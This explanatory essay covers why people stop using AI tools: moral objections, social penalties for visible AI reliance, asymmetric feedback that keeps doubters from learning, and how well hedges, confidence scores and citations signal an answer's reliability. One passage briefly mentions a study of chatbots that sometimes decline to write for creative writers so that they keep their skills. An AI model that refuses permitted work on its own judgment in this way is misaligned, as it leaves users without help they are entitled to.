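Someone who stops using an AI tool over privacy is judging the company behind it. Suppose a therapist uses a chatbot to turn her session notes into letters to her patients' doctors. The letters are excellent, but she stops when she realises she doesn't know who can read the notes. Proof that the chatbot makes fewer mistakes than she does wouldn't reassure her. Software that ran on her own computer might reassure her, or a contract that barred the company from keeping the notes.

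Her trust in the chatbot's letters could be well calibrated while her trust in its privacy is too low. To find out, researchers would have to compare what she believes the company does with her notes to what it actually does.

Moral objectors think it is wrong to use AI, either at all or for a particular purpose. In *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists*, one scientist would use AI tools only "if I am desperate", because of their environmental impact, and another saw "serious ethical concerns in the training of these models". Both objections would apply even to a model that made no mistakes, since it would still use electricity and have been trained on the same data.

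In *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) asked representative samples of Americans about several uses of AI. Between 6% and 44% opposed AI outright, depending on the use. Most opponents said their views wouldn't change even if AI proved safe and beneficial, which the team takes as a mark of moral conviction. The researchers later invited participants back for a task in which using AI would have benefited them. People who had scored one standard deviation above average on moralization used AI 42% less than people with average scores.

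The scores came from surveys taken 75 or 573 days before the task, so the task can't have shaped them. But before the first survey, some people may have started avoiding AI and then come to see it as wrong.

The objectors usually gave practical reasons for their opposition, which makes it hard to find out why people stop using AI tools. Someone who says AI makes too many mistakes may object on moral grounds, but a survey would record her as doubting its accuracy. Asking what would make her use the tool again should help, because a lower error rate wouldn't satisfy a moral objector.

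People who enjoy a task or take pride in it decide whether to use AI by judging whether the task is worth doing themselves. Someone who likes crosswords has no use for a program that solves them all. At work, doing a task by hand may also help people understand it. One scientist opposed AI in programming because "I need to know what my code does", and thought writing the code was the best way to know. Only five of the scientists gave reasons like this one, based on professional standards.

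People who fear losing a skill are judging how the tool will affect their own abilities. *Beyond Compliance* (2026) addresses this worry among creative writers and studies chatbots that sometimes decline to write for them. A better tool can make the worry stronger, since its users have less reason to practise. Users of a perfect tool wouldn't need the skill to catch its mistakes, but they might still need it in an exam or if they lost access to the tool, as most of Microsoft's engineers were due to lose Claude Code.

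### When an evaluator can see who relied on AI

The best experimental evidence is about people's fear of how they will look. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (Almog, 2026) reports a field experiment with 450 US freelancers hired in July 2025 through Upwork, an online marketplace for remote work. Each worker sorted 50 blurred images into 16 categories, such as dog, clock and truck. After making a first choice for each image, they could switch to an AI's recommendation, which they had been told was right 85% of the time. The job paid $10, and 30% of the workers would get an offer to repeat it for $20, depending partly on scores from a human resources specialist.

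Almog randomly varied what the specialist would see about each worker. For a third of the workers, the specialist would see only the percentage of their final answers that were right. For the rest, the specialist would also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer. All the workers knew what the specialist would see, and that the specialist had been told to favour whoever would be most accurate at the same task with the same AI.

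| | Reliance hidden | Reliance visible |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer, all images | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Switched, when the AI disagreed | 64.0% | 56.0% |
| First answer right | 55.3% | 56.1% |
| Final answer right | 79.1% | 76.4% |
| Workers who beat the AI's own 85% | 24.7% | 18.5% |

Workers whose reliance was visible accepted less advice and got fewer images right. They spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but the small difference in first-answer accuracy could be due to chance. They also didn't get better at spotting bad advice. When Almog randomly undid 14% of the switches in the other group's results, that group's accuracy fell to about the same level. Both groups had the same AI and the same information about it, so the visible group's caution can't have come from a lower opinion of the AI's accuracy.

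To find out what the workers feared, Almog let each worker choose a sentence of praise for her public feedback on Upwork, about her effort, her skill or her confidence in her own judgment. Workers in the visible groups learned that the feedback would also state whether they had relied on the AI more than average. Of these workers, 25.8% chose confidence in their judgment, compared with 11.9% of the others. Almog concludes that workers feared heavy reliance on the AI would suggest they lacked that confidence.

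Effort was still the most popular choice in both groups. Almog had also reminded the visible groups that heavy reliance might worry future employers, which may have influenced their choice. But 283 workers gave similar answers to a later questionnaire. They rated confidence in their judgment as the least important of the three traits to show employers in general, but the most important in work with AI.

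Half of the workers whose reliance on the AI was visible also learned that Almog had vouched for their good record to the specialist, but they used the AI no more than the other half. Many said this assurance had raised the specialist's expectations, which they tried to meet by using less AI.

The workers were right to expect a penalty, at least from one another. Almog had 93 returning workers score 20 profiles of their peers, and paid them more if the people they rated highly did well. Each extra percentage point of accuracy raised a score by about 1 point, and each extra point of AI reliance lowered it by 0.36. Three more switches therefore lowered a score slightly more than one wrong answer did. Some of this penalty may have been sensible, because if two workers have the same final accuracy, the one who switched less probably got more right on her own.

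Almog's model describes how a penalty changes a worker's best choice. Let κ (kappa) be the chance that the AI is right, and λ (lambda) the penalty for one switch, measured in right answers. A worker who wants the highest score should switch when her confidence in her own answer is no higher than

κ − λ

If the AI is right 85% of the time (κ = 0.85) and there is no penalty for following its advice, a worker should switch to its answer unless she is more than 85% sure of her own. A penalty of λ = 0.36 lowers that cut-off to 49%. A worker who is 60% sure will then keep her answer even though the AI is more likely to be right. She judges the AI's accuracy correctly but rejects its advice because she wants to be rehired.

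People also avoid AI when no job is at stake. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, Almog (2025) gave 220 people a similar task, with a bonus that depended only on accuracy. Everyone learned whether they had won the bonus in a short video call at the end, and half knew that the caller would also compare their AI use with the average. That half switched to the AI's answer 4.5 percentage points less often, and their accuracy was 2.7 percentage points lower.

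These workers reduced their reliance on the AI without giving it up. Even in the visible groups, they followed its advice in more than half of the cases where it disagreed with them. An employee who could choose among tools and was watched for months might go further, but neither experiment lasted long enough to test this.

### What people lose by using AI openly

Other researchers have found social penalties for using AI in many kinds of work. In *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*, Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025) ran four experiments with 4,439 people. They found that people who use AI at work expect others to see them as less competent and less motivated, and that others do see them that way. Reif said in PsyPost's *People who use AI may pay a social price* that the idea came from employees who hesitated to use generative AI because of the social dynamics, not problems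 with its output.

Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, showed 1,026 engineers the same code and told some of them that its author had used AI. According to Dataconomy's *Fear of judgment deters women from AI tools* (2025), those engineers rated the author's competence at 6.18 on an 11-point scale, compared with 6.80 among engineers who read nothing about AI. Both groups rated the code about the same. The drop in competence ratings was 0.83 points for female authors and 0.41 for male authors, so women have more reason to avoid AI or hide that they use it.

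Some people also pay AI users less. In *The AI Penalization Effect*, Kim, Schweitzer and colleagues (2025) asked 505 people to set a real bonus of up to $5 for a worker who had written a social media post. The researchers told half the participants that the worker had used AI, whether or not this was true. The average bonus was $2.28 for workers described as AI users and $3.27 for the others.

In another of their studies, people imagined hiring a graphic designer for a job that would take about an hour. They offered $33 if the designer asked to use AI and $47 if nobody mentioned it. At those prices, a designer who needs an hour without AI would have to finish in 42 minutes with it to earn the same hourly rate. In a later version, help from another designer raised the average offer from $48.60 to $53.60, while help from AI lowered it to $35.30. Kim and colleagues found that people thought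 AI users deserved less credit, and that this affected pay less when a contract fixed the bonus.

The penalty may shrink as AI becomes ordinary. *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (2026) found no penalty for disclosed AI use in code review among people used to working with AI, and could rule out a penalty as large as the one Gai and colleagues had found. Only 41% of the reviewers in Gai and colleagues' experiment had adopted AI, and those who had showed no penalty either. The newer experiment also described the human as the author and the AI as an assistant, which may have reduced any penalty.

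Kornowicz, Pape and Thommes (2025), in *Would I regret being different?*, found something similar with regret. They asked people in the UK to imagine being a new consultant whose report had disappointed a client. People reported more regret if they had used AI than if they had asked a senior analyst, but the difference was smaller when AI was what others at the firm normally used. Someone who stopped using a tool for fear of judgment may come back to it once her colleagues use it openly, even if the tool hasn't improved.

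### Why so few non-users mention judgment

This evidence seems to clash with Pew's survey, in which only 3% of people who don't use chatbots named fear of judgment as a major reason. Either people hide this motive, or Pew's non-users differ from the people in the experiments.

People seem to hide their AI use. Ling, Kale and Imas (2026), in *Underreporting of AI use*, asked 338 university students how much they used AI and how much their peers did. The two answers differed by 30 percentage points, according to KQED, which notes that students may have understated their own use, overestimated their peers' or both. In *Stuck in a Spiral* (2026), a study of 19 computing students, one switched tabs near a professor, and some dimmed their screens.

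Shame could distort Pew's results, because people may not admit that they fear judgment, and some who use chatbots secretly may say that they never do. But the distortion would have to be very large to make fear of judgment a leading reason. If only one in five people with this motive admitted it, the true figure would be 15%, about half the share who said not knowing how to use chatbots was a major reason.

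Differences between the groups probably explain more. Gottfried and colleagues report that three-quarters of Americans aged 65 and over don't use chatbots. Many of them are retired and have no manager to impress, while Almog's workers were competing for a job and knew that someone would see their choices. People who fear judgment can also keep using AI without mentioning it, and Pew would count them as users. In *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026), one respondent was proud of work done with AI but careful about disclosing it because "there is a stigma".

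Fear of judgment should drive people away from AI tools mainly where they can't hide their use, such as on a work system that records it. Employers who track AI use may be able to test this by comparing teams whose managers see individual records with teams whose managers see only totals. Surveys could also borrow Ling and colleagues' method and ask non-users why people they know avoid chatbots.

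### Low reliance without low trust

Using AI less for these reasons is not the same as trusting it too little. The therapist, the crossword solver and Almog's workers may all have accurate beliefs about how often the tool is right, in which case their trust is calibrated however little they use it. Almog's visible groups did rely too little on the AI. A researcher who saw only their answers might diagnose algorithm aversion and recommend telling them the AI's success rate, which they already knew. Almog suggests changing the workplace instead, for example by making individual choices less visible or presenting reliance on AI as a sign of adaptability.

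Stopping for reasons unrelated to accuracy can still do harm. In Almog's study, workers labeled about 27 fewer images correctly per 1,000 because they knew someone was watching. *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (2026), an interview study of workplaces, found that when people remove the signs of AI use from their work, their colleagues have less chance to learn from them. People who stop also give up any benefit the tool would have brought them. Among employees who use AI, 65% reported positive effects on their work and 21% called it transformational (Jones, 2026, *Why your employees aren't using AI*). These people chose to use AI, so those who refuse it might gain less.

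Researchers disagree about whether refusing AI is reasonable. Marginal Revolution's summary of the moralization research, *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026), argues that someone who offers several reasons, each of which fails under mild scrutiny, is probably expressing a feeling. On this view, people turn down real benefits for reasons they haven't examined. But a person can have several good reasons at once. If she objects to training models on artists' work without permission, showing her that a chatbot uses little electricity, or that AI is safe and useful, doesn't answer that objection. It isn't irrational for her to say that such evidence wouldn't change her mind, though paying the artists might. Oldemburgo de Mello (2026), in *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?*, accepts that a categorical objection to AI could be reasonable, and asks whether it is,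 given what we know about AI and about how people come to moralize things.

Kim and colleagues' results support a more practical defence of refusing to use AI. A freelancer whose clients pay a third less for work done with AI may be better off without it. Almog describes similar behaviour as lost productivity. Both views can be right, because the employer loses accuracy while the worker protects her reputation.

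Whether refusing an AI tool is a loss depends partly on who is affected. Someone who solves crosswords by hand gives up only her own time. But if a radiologist switched off a more accurate tool because she enjoyed reading scans herself, her patients would get less accurate readings.

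## Why people who leave do not learn whether they were right

Someone who gives up an AI tool because she expects errors, rather than on moral grounds, needs to know how often it is right, but by leaving she loses the easiest way to find out. If she had trusted the tool too much, she would have kept using it, run into its errors and lowered her opinion. If she trusts it too little, leaving means she gets no evidence that would raise her opinion. People learn whether something deserves their trust only when they trust it, which psychologists call asymmetric feedback.

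### A trust game between strangers

The best-known experiment on asymmetric feedback is about trusting people, not machines. As Dean describes it in *The Trust Gap*, each of the 120 participants in Fetchenhauer and Dunning's *Why So Cynical?* (2010) had €7.50, which she could keep or hand to a stranger. If she handed it over, it grew to €30, and the stranger either returned €15 or kept everything. Trusting the stranger therefore earned her more on average than keeping the money if the stranger was more than 50% likely to share.

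*Trust as a personal resource*, by Fetchenhauer, Dunning and colleagues, describes an experiment in which participants watched short videos of 56 strangers and decided whether to trust each one. One group never learned what any of the strangers had done. A second group learned this only for the strangers they had trusted, as people do in ordinary life. A third group learned it for every stranger.

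Participants expected 52% of the strangers to share, and 80% did. The group with feedback on everyone raised its estimate to 71% and handed over the money 70.1% of the time. The other two groups stayed as cynical as before. Fetchenhauer and colleagues now write that full feedback eliminated the bias, but the original paper's claim that it reduced the bias is more accurate, since 71% is still well below 80%.

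Surprisingly, people who got feedback only on the strangers they trusted didn't learn more, even though most of those strangers must have shared. They may have credited their own judgment. A participant who trusted 28 people and saw 22 of them share could conclude that she was good at spotting honest faces. Likewise, someone who gives a chatbot only the tasks she considers easy can attribute its successes to her choice of tasks and keep thinking it would fail at the others.

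Full feedback can also make people rely more on AI. Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, asked 1,511 people to predict whether couples who had met at speed-dating events would want a second date. Participants predicted alone, then revised their answers after seeing an AI's prediction. After each couple, some participants learned the actual outcome, whether or not they had followed the AI. This feedback increased their reliance on the AI more than explanations of its predictions did. The researchers had chosen a task at which AI does better than people, so relying on it more was reasonable.

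But participants' accuracy improved only modestly. Some moved past the AI's prediction and others moved away from it. Those who followed the AI and then saw that their own first guess had been closer trusted the AI much less afterwards. Jones and colleagues had better results with a chatbot. When participants learned the right answers, they matched their reliance to the chatbot's accuracy over a few conversations.

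### The hot stove effect

*Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001) described a similar trap, the hot stove effect, named after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and then avoided cold ones too. Denrell and March proposed that people's aversion to risk and change, which researchers usually attribute to character or culture, could come from how they learn. If an option does badly at first, people stop trying it, so they never find out whether they were just unlucky.

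Denrell (2024) proves in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that people will underrate an option on average if they try it less after a bad start, even if they don't avoid it completely. In his example, the option's payoffs average zero. A learner tries it twice, then ten more times if the first two payoffs averaged above zero, but only once more if they averaged below. If the first two averaged +1, their total is 2. The ten later payoffs will add about zero, so her final average will be about 2/12, or 0.17. If the first two averaged −1, her final average will be about −2/3, or −0.67. Good and bad starts are equally likely, but a bad start has four times the effect on her final opinion.

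Averaged over all possible starts, her final estimate is

−σ√k(h − l) / (√(2π)(k + l)(k + h))

where σ is the standard deviation of the payoffs, k is the number of early tries, and h and l are the numbers of later tries after a good and a bad start. With k = 2, h = 10, l = 1 and σ = 1, this comes to −0.14, and 58.7% of learners end up with an estimate below zero. They all average their payoffs correctly. The bias comes from h being larger than l, and it disappears if the two are equal.

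The same thing would happen with an AI tool that is right 70% of the time. Suppose a user tries it on two tasks, then on ten more if both answers were right, but on only one more if either was wrong:

| First two answers | Chance | Later tasks | Share of right answers she has seen by the end, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 49% | 10 | 75% |
| One right | 42% | 1 | 57% |
| Neither right | 9% | 1 | 23% |

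The average across all such users is 63%, although the tool is right 70% of the time.

A careful user could allow for having seen only three answers. Denrell considers Bayesian learners, who give less weight to small samples, and finds that their beliefs are right on average. But more than half of them still come to think their option is worse than average, although only half of the options are. In one of his examples, as many as 57.7% do. These learners have less evidence, so they are less sure of their opinion and it tends to be only mildly negative.

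Conversely, Denrell proves that people who sample an option more after a bad start overestimate it on average. A company that retests only the tools that did badly in a first trial would correct its unfair rejections, but would not catch the tools that did well by luck.

Unlike the cat, someone who stops using an AI tool before seeing it fail hasn't had a bad result from it. Her low opinion may come from a news story or a general dislike of AI. But Denrell's argument about what happens next still applies, since she has stopped collecting evidence about the tool. We can't tell from his results whether people's opinions of AI tools are too low overall, because that also depends on their initial opinions. Many people start out too optimistic, such as those who overestimated how much time a chatbot would save them.

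### How a group's opinion can get worse

Suppose 100 paralegals can use a tool that is right 70% of the time and, as in the earlier example, is worth using if it is right more than 52% of the time. Half of them expect it to be right 90% of the time and half expect 40%. Only the optimists use the tool and check its summaries, so only they learn how often it is right.

| | Expected accuracy at first | Use the tool? | Expected accuracy later |
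|---|---|---|---|
| 50 optimists | 90% | Yes | 70% |
| 50 pessimists | 40% | No | 40% |
| Average | 65% | | 55% |

The average belief starts 5 points too low and ends 15 points too low, even though nobody has reasoned badly and half of the group is now exactly right. The average falls because only the people who thought too highly of the tool have changed their minds.

If the pessimists had expected 60%, they would have used the tool and learned that it was right 70% of the time. Small underestimates therefore get corrected through use, while larger ones last. Very high trust can also go uncorrected for a while. Someone who expects 97% accuracy won't check the tool's summaries, so she will learn about its errors only when they cause trouble.

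Now suppose the tool is right only 45% of the time. The optimists find this out and leave, and the pessimists never start. All 100 are right not to use the tool, but only the 50 who tried it know that. In a real office, the pessimists could ask their colleagues, though the answers might be too vague to tell them whether they were right.

### What a trial is worth

A pessimist who is unsure of her opinion could try the tool for a while. Suppose a paralegal thinks there is an 80% chance that the tool is right only 30% of the time and a 20% chance that it is right 95% of the time. On average, she expects it to be right 43% of the time. That is below 52%, so if she considers only the next contract, she should write the summary herself.

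Suppose she tries the tool on five contracts, checks each summary, and soon finds out whether each was right. As before, working alone takes 60 minutes, and using the tool and checking its summary takes 20 + 84(1 − p) minutes, where p is the chance that a summary is right.

| | Tool is right 30% of the time | Tool is right 95% of the time | Average, given her beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes per contract with checks | 78.8 | 24.2 | 67.9 |
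| Difference from working alone | 18.8 longer | 35.8 shorter | 7.9 longer |
| Difference over five trials | 94 longer | 179 shorter | 39 longer |
| Chance that at least four of five are right | 3% | 98% | 22% |

The trial therefore takes her about 39 extra minutes on average. She decides in advance to keep the tool only if at least four of the five summaries are right. This rule will almost always lead her to keep a good tool and drop a bad one. Over all the possibilities, each later contract then saves her an average of

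0.2 × 0.98 × 35.8 − 0.8 × 0.03 × 18.8 ≈ 6.5 minutes

The time she saves on six later contracts almost exactly makes up for the time the trial took, and the seventh puts her ahead. If she has only three more contracts to summarise this year, she should leave without trying the tool. If she has 50, the trial and the 45 contracts after it will save her a little over four hours on average. Two people with the same opinion of the tool can therefore be right to make different choices about leaving early, because one has more work ahead than the other.

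She can also shorten the trial by stopping after two wrong summaries, because she can then no longer reach four correct out of five. She would drop a bad tool after fewer than three contracts on average, and the expected time lost to the trial would fall from 39 minutes to about 7. Two later contracts would then be enough to make the trial worthwhile.

The trial is useful because the paralegal is uncertain about the tool. A colleague who was sure that it was right exactly 43% of the time would expect the same accuracy on average, but she would have no reason to try it because no result would change her mind. Being nearly sure also makes a trial less useful. If the paralegal thought there was only a 5% chance that the tool was good, the full five-contract trial would be worthwhile only if she had about 67 or more later contracts.

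The calculation also holds only if she finds out whether the summaries were right. Jones and colleagues point out that people mostly ask chatbots about things they don't already know. The results of financial, dietary or career advice may take a long time to appear, and some historical, interpersonal and political questions never get a decisive answer. She would learn little from a trial on tasks like these, and would have to rely on tests by people who could check the answers.

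### Evidence from AI users

If asymmetric feedback affects trust in AI tools, people who use them should generally trust them more than people who don't. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt, 2026) reports a survey from August and September 2026 with 242 usable responses from software developers, most of them in Germany. The survey measured trust with four statements, such as "For many tasks, I trust my AI tools more than I trust myself," and usage by how often people used coding agents and how long they had used AI tools. The correlation between the two scores was 0.58 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one), so usage statistically accounts for about a third of the variation in trust (0.58² = 0.34).

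Ververs and colleagues acknowledge that agreement with two of the four statements would rise with usage almost by definition. These were that AI tools make the respondent more productive and that she lets them do more as she gains experience. But heavier users were also less likely to think that AI coding tools are over-hyped, and more likely to trust the tools over themselves.

The correlation between use and trust doesn't show that using the tools raised anyone's trust. In the example of the 100 paralegals, users end up at 70% trust and non-users at 40%, even though use lowered the optimists' trust from 90% to 70%. The same correlation would appear if people who already liked AI used it more and nobody learned anything.

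Twenty-seven of the developers had tried a coding agent only once or twice, and some of them probably stopped early. Ververs and colleagues counted them as non-users, along with 29 who had never used one. Comparing the two groups' trust scores would help show whether briefly trying an agent changes people's opinions.

In *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, Zou (2026) found a similar gap among consumers. Her June 2026 survey asked 1,999 US adults who used at least one AI assistant to rank the companies' assistants by trust. Anthropic's Claude was in the top three for 76% of its users and 41% of people who had heard of it but didn't use it. ChatGPT was in the top three for 54% of people who had heard of it but didn't use it, 24 points lower than among its users.

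Zou describes trust in Claude as earned through use, but she acknowledges that her survey can't show whether use raises trust or people who already trust Claude choose to use it. The sizes of the gaps are some evidence that use matters, since people who haven't used an assistant have to judge it by its reputation, and ChatGPT is much better known. But most people have tried ChatGPT, while people who choose a less famous assistant probably have a reason to like it, so choice could also explain the larger gap. A ranking also doesn't show whether people trust any of the assistants enough.

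To separate the two explanations, researchers need to ask the same people before and after they use a tool. Shoghli, Banani Ardecani and Mohamadi Hezaveh (2026), in *Persona Migration and Expectation Recalibration in Generative AI Adoption*, did this when North Carolina's Department of Transportation gave about 175 employees Microsoft 365 Copilot for eight weeks. Employees rated their trust in it from 1 to 5 before getting access and again in the last week, and 124 gave usable answers both times. Their average trust barely changed, from 3.20 to 3.24.

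The average hid larger changes. Shoghli and colleagues had sorted the employees into three groups by their first answers about Copilot's usefulness, its ease of use, their trust in it and their plans to use it:

| Group at the start | People | Trust before | Trust after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 35 | 2.61 | 2.84 |
| Cautiously positive | 70 | 3.22 | 3.37 |
| Champions | 19 | 4.22 | 3.53 |

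The gap between champions and sceptics shrank from 1.61 points to 0.69, as we would expect if people with access to a tool learn from it and correct their opinions in both directions. The situation also resembles the trust game, because the department had given sceptics the tool and trained them to use it, so they had a chance to discover that they were wrong.

But some of the narrowing would have happened even if nobody had learned anything, because people's survey answers vary from one day to the next. Employees whose answers put them among the champions were more likely than usual to have been in a good mood about Copilot that day, so their next answers would probably be closer to average. The same goes for sceptics on a bad day. Shoghli and colleagues had no comparison group of employees without Copilot, which would have shown how much of the change was due to this effect, called regression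 to the mean.

By the end, 14 of the 35 sceptics had joined the cautiously positive group, and their trust had risen from 2.91 to 3.52. The trust of the other 21 hardly changed, going from 2.42 to 2.39. Asymmetric feedback would explain this if they had left Copilot mostly unused, but they may instead have used it a lot and confirmed their doubts. Usage logs could show which happened, and Shoghli and colleagues suggest linking them to survey answers in future studies.

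### Trust surveys that reach only current users

Because doubters leave, surveys of a tool's current users will tend to overstate how much people trust it. In Zou's survey, about 43% of the people who had heard of Claude had used it in the past month. Of these users, 76% put Claude in their top three, compared with 41% of non-users, for a weighted average of about 56% among everyone who had heard of it. Surveying only Claude's users would have put the figure 20 points higher. Even 56% is probably too high for the general public, because Zou surveyed only people who used some AI assistant.

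Average trust among current users can also rise without anyone changing their mind. Suppose the 21 unmoved sceptics in North Carolina had given up Copilot, and the department had sent its second survey only to people still using it. Average trust among the remaining 103 would have been 3.42 instead of 3.24. The department would have reported a rise of 0.22 points, five times the real one, and might have credited its training programme. Surveying everyone who was given access, including people who have stopped, avoids this error if enough of them reply. In this study, 42 of the 175 didn't answer the second survey. They had trusted Copilot about as much as the others at the start, but nobody knows how much they trusted it at the end.

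Current users may be better people to ask than non-users about how reliable the tool is, as opposed to how many people trust it. In the paralegal example, the users were right and the non-users were wrong. But users also drop the tool for particular tasks. In North Carolina, 71% of the employees whose opinion of Copilot held steady or improved had expected to use it for data and charts, and 44% reported doing so. Among those whose opinion got worse, the share fell from 86% to 38%. Use for summarising and for communication such as drafting emails held up better. The employees' later opinions of Copilot therefore probably depend mostly on the tasks they kept using it for, and would be a poor guide for a colleague who works mainly with spreadsheets.

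## What an answer tells the user about its own reliability

Users wouldn't need other people's opinions of an AI tool if each answer came with a good indication of how likely it was to be right. Developers have tried hedges such as "I'm not sure, but...", confidence scores, links to sources, notices about the tool's weaknesses, and refusals to answer. Each could lead people to check answers more often, accept fewer wrong ones, or stop using the tool.

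A cue about an answer's reliability must differ between right and wrong answers to improve what Lee and See call resolution, the match between trust and performance from case to case. A warning that appears under every answer can only raise or lower trust in all of them.

### Hedges

Chatbots' hedges do differ between right and wrong answers, but not by much. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that language models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%. For 1,000 answers, those percentages work out roughly as follows:

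| | Wrong | Right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 110 | 62 | 172 |
| Not hedged | 334 | 494 | 828 |
| Total | 444 | 556 | 1,000 |

A user who checked only the hedged answers would miss three-quarters of the errors. Some questions left out information the models needed, such as who or what the question was about. The models answered these questions incorrectly 52.0% of the time, but mentioned the gap or stated an assumption in only 27 of 471 answers.

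As an illustration, imagine that the paralegal's tool had this record, although the figures come from test questions, not contract summaries. If she checked every summary, she would spend about 57 minutes per contract. If she wrote the summary herself whenever the AI's was hedged and checked the rest, she would spend about 56. If the tool hedged every wrong summary and no right ones, she could accept the unhedged ones without checking, and her average would fall to about 32 minutes. Hedges could therefore save her a lot of time if they were better placed than these, which save her almost none.

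Badly placed hedges also put people off right answers. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), people worked with an AI over a series of turns and could accept or reject its contributions. In one condition, hedges were placed correctly, on all 36 turns where the AI was wrong and no others. Acceptance of those turns fell from 59% to 34%, while acceptance of the right turns hardly changed.

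In another condition, the AI hedged on turns flagged by a measure of its own uncertainty. The measure flagged 42 turns, 29 wrong and 13 right. People accepted 41% of the flagged wrong turns instead of 57%, a drop that could be due to chance, and 49% of the flagged right turns instead of 87%. Someone who went through all 42 would on average accept about 4.6 fewer wrong turns and 4.8 fewer right ones, so the hedges did about as much harm as good. People also accepted slightly more of the errors that had no hedge (62% against 56%), perhaps because they took the missing hedge as a sign that the answer was right.

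*Learning from AVA* (Karnatak, Chatila and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier, more encouraging experiment in which phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." reduced over-reliance and improved people's accuracy. The newer results don't contradict this finding, but they suggest that the benefit depends on where the hedges appear.

### Confidence scores

*A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) showed the danger of misplaced confidence. Participants saw 60 answers from a simulated AI, each with a confidence score. They judged whether each answer was right and bet up to 10 cents on their judgment. The questions were about invented facts, so nobody could look them up.

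One group saw confidence scores that were higher for right answers throughout. A second group saw ten answers scored this way, then five wrong answers with scores of 70% or more, then 45 answers scored like the first ten. The second group bet 5 cents on average and judged 78% of the answers correctly, compared with 7 cents and 89% in the first group. Five right answers with low scores lowered people's bets less than the five confident errors did. A single confident error had no clear effect.

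People who bet less after confident errors are reacting to failures they have seen, so they aren't giving up on a tool before seeing it fail. But a developer who worries that hedges will drive users away should also consider how confident errors affect users who stay long enough to notice them.

Behzad and colleagues tested scores with a real model, the one that predicted whether people in California earned more than $80,000 a year. Their 272 participants each judged 40 people, earned a bonus for accuracy and learned the right answer after each decision. One group worked alone. The others saw the AI's prediction, either by itself or with one of three kinds of extra information:

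| What participants saw | Average share right |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| Prediction only | 79.0% |
| Prediction, after being told at the start that the AI is right 80% of the time | 79.6% |
| Prediction, with the model's confidence in it | 82.5% |
| Prediction, with the AI's accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people working alone. They also beat the AI, which was right on 80% of these cases.

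The researchers had chosen the cases so that the confidence score was low for half of the AI's errors and misleadingly high for the other half. Their statistical model gives rough estimates of how often a typical participant followed the AI:

| | Prediction only | With confidence | With accuracy for similar people |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 93% | 96% | 97% |
| AI wrong, low score | 62% | 50% | 48% |
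| AI wrong, high score | 84% | 94% | 91% |

People rejected more of the errors that the scores flagged but accepted more of the errors that went unflagged, so they followed about as many wrong predictions as before. Most of the improvement came from following right predictions more often. The scores therefore mainly reduced under-reliance, which is useful but probably isn't what most people expect from a display of uncertainty.

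### Do hedges and scores make people check or leave?

There is much less evidence about whether people check answers or stop using a tool than about whether they accept answers. *U-Lens* (2026) lists what researchers have found that worded uncertainty can change, including trust, reliance, agreement and task performance, but the list doesn't include checking or continued use. Participants in the betting experiment had no way to check answers, and those judging incomes had only the table of facts they had already seen.

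In F-Secure's *AI chatbots* (2026), a survey of 1,500 users in the US and UK, 35.5% said they rarely or never check answers that sound confident. Adding hedges to doubtful answers might lead some of these people to check them, but the survey didn't test that. F-Secure sells security products, and people may misreport their own habits.

The same survey suggests that people can have doubts about a chatbot and keep using it. Among active users, 83.9% were concerned about at least two problems with chatbots and still used them at least weekly. Because that figure covers only active users, it leaves out anyone who stopped using chatbots because of their doubts.

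Behzad and colleagues came a little closer to measuring whether people would stop using the AI by asking participants what percentage of their bonus they would give up to keep its suggestions if they did the task again. Neither confidence scores nor accuracy figures for similar people significantly changed their answers. This suggests showing uncertainty didn't make the AI much less attractive, although the question was hypothetical and each group had only about 50 people.

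### Sources and links

A link to a source can make an answer quicker to check, though it doesn't measure the answer's reliability. As in the paralegal's case, quicker checks give people less reason to stop using the tool or to accept its answers blindly.

Links to sources help people only if they open them, and they rarely do. Pew Research Center analysed the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025 and found that they clicked on a link inside Google's AI summary in only 1% of visits to pages that had one. Many of those summaries probably didn't need checking, but developers still can't assume that users have read the sources an answer cites.

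A link may reassure people who don't open it, even when it shouldn't. Karnatak and colleagues cite research finding that many sources given by language models only partly support the claims they accompany. A user who treats a link as evidence would then trust the answer too much, and the answers that most need checking would look the same as the rest.

Karnatak and colleagues designed AVA, an assistant that answers questions about public policy from a library of World Bank reports, so that users could easily check its answers. Each factual claim links to a page of a report, and hovering over the link shows the relevant passage. Of the 118 users who rated AVA in a final survey, 82.2% agreed that its answers were accurate and trustworthy. In a separate survey of 100 users, 65% found the citations relevant. The 20 people the researchers interviewed said their trust came partly from the links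 and partly from the World Bank's name.

These results are weak evidence about people who gave up AVA, because those who answered the final survey were probably among the more satisfied. The results also don't show whether the links changed anyone's mind about an answer. AVA's logs could help if they record which links people open, since a user who opens a source and then rewrites her question has probably found a problem.

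### Notices about what the tool is bad at

In the income experiment, participants saw how often the AI was right for people similar to the one they were judging, such as 82.5%, beside its overall accuracy of 80%. These figures gave some indication of where the AI was weaker. To produce them, Behzad and colleagues trained a second, simpler model to recognise the cases that the first model got wrong, and this model sorted people into groups. It was right only 66% of the time about whether the first model had made a mistake, yet its figures helped about as much as confidence scores did.

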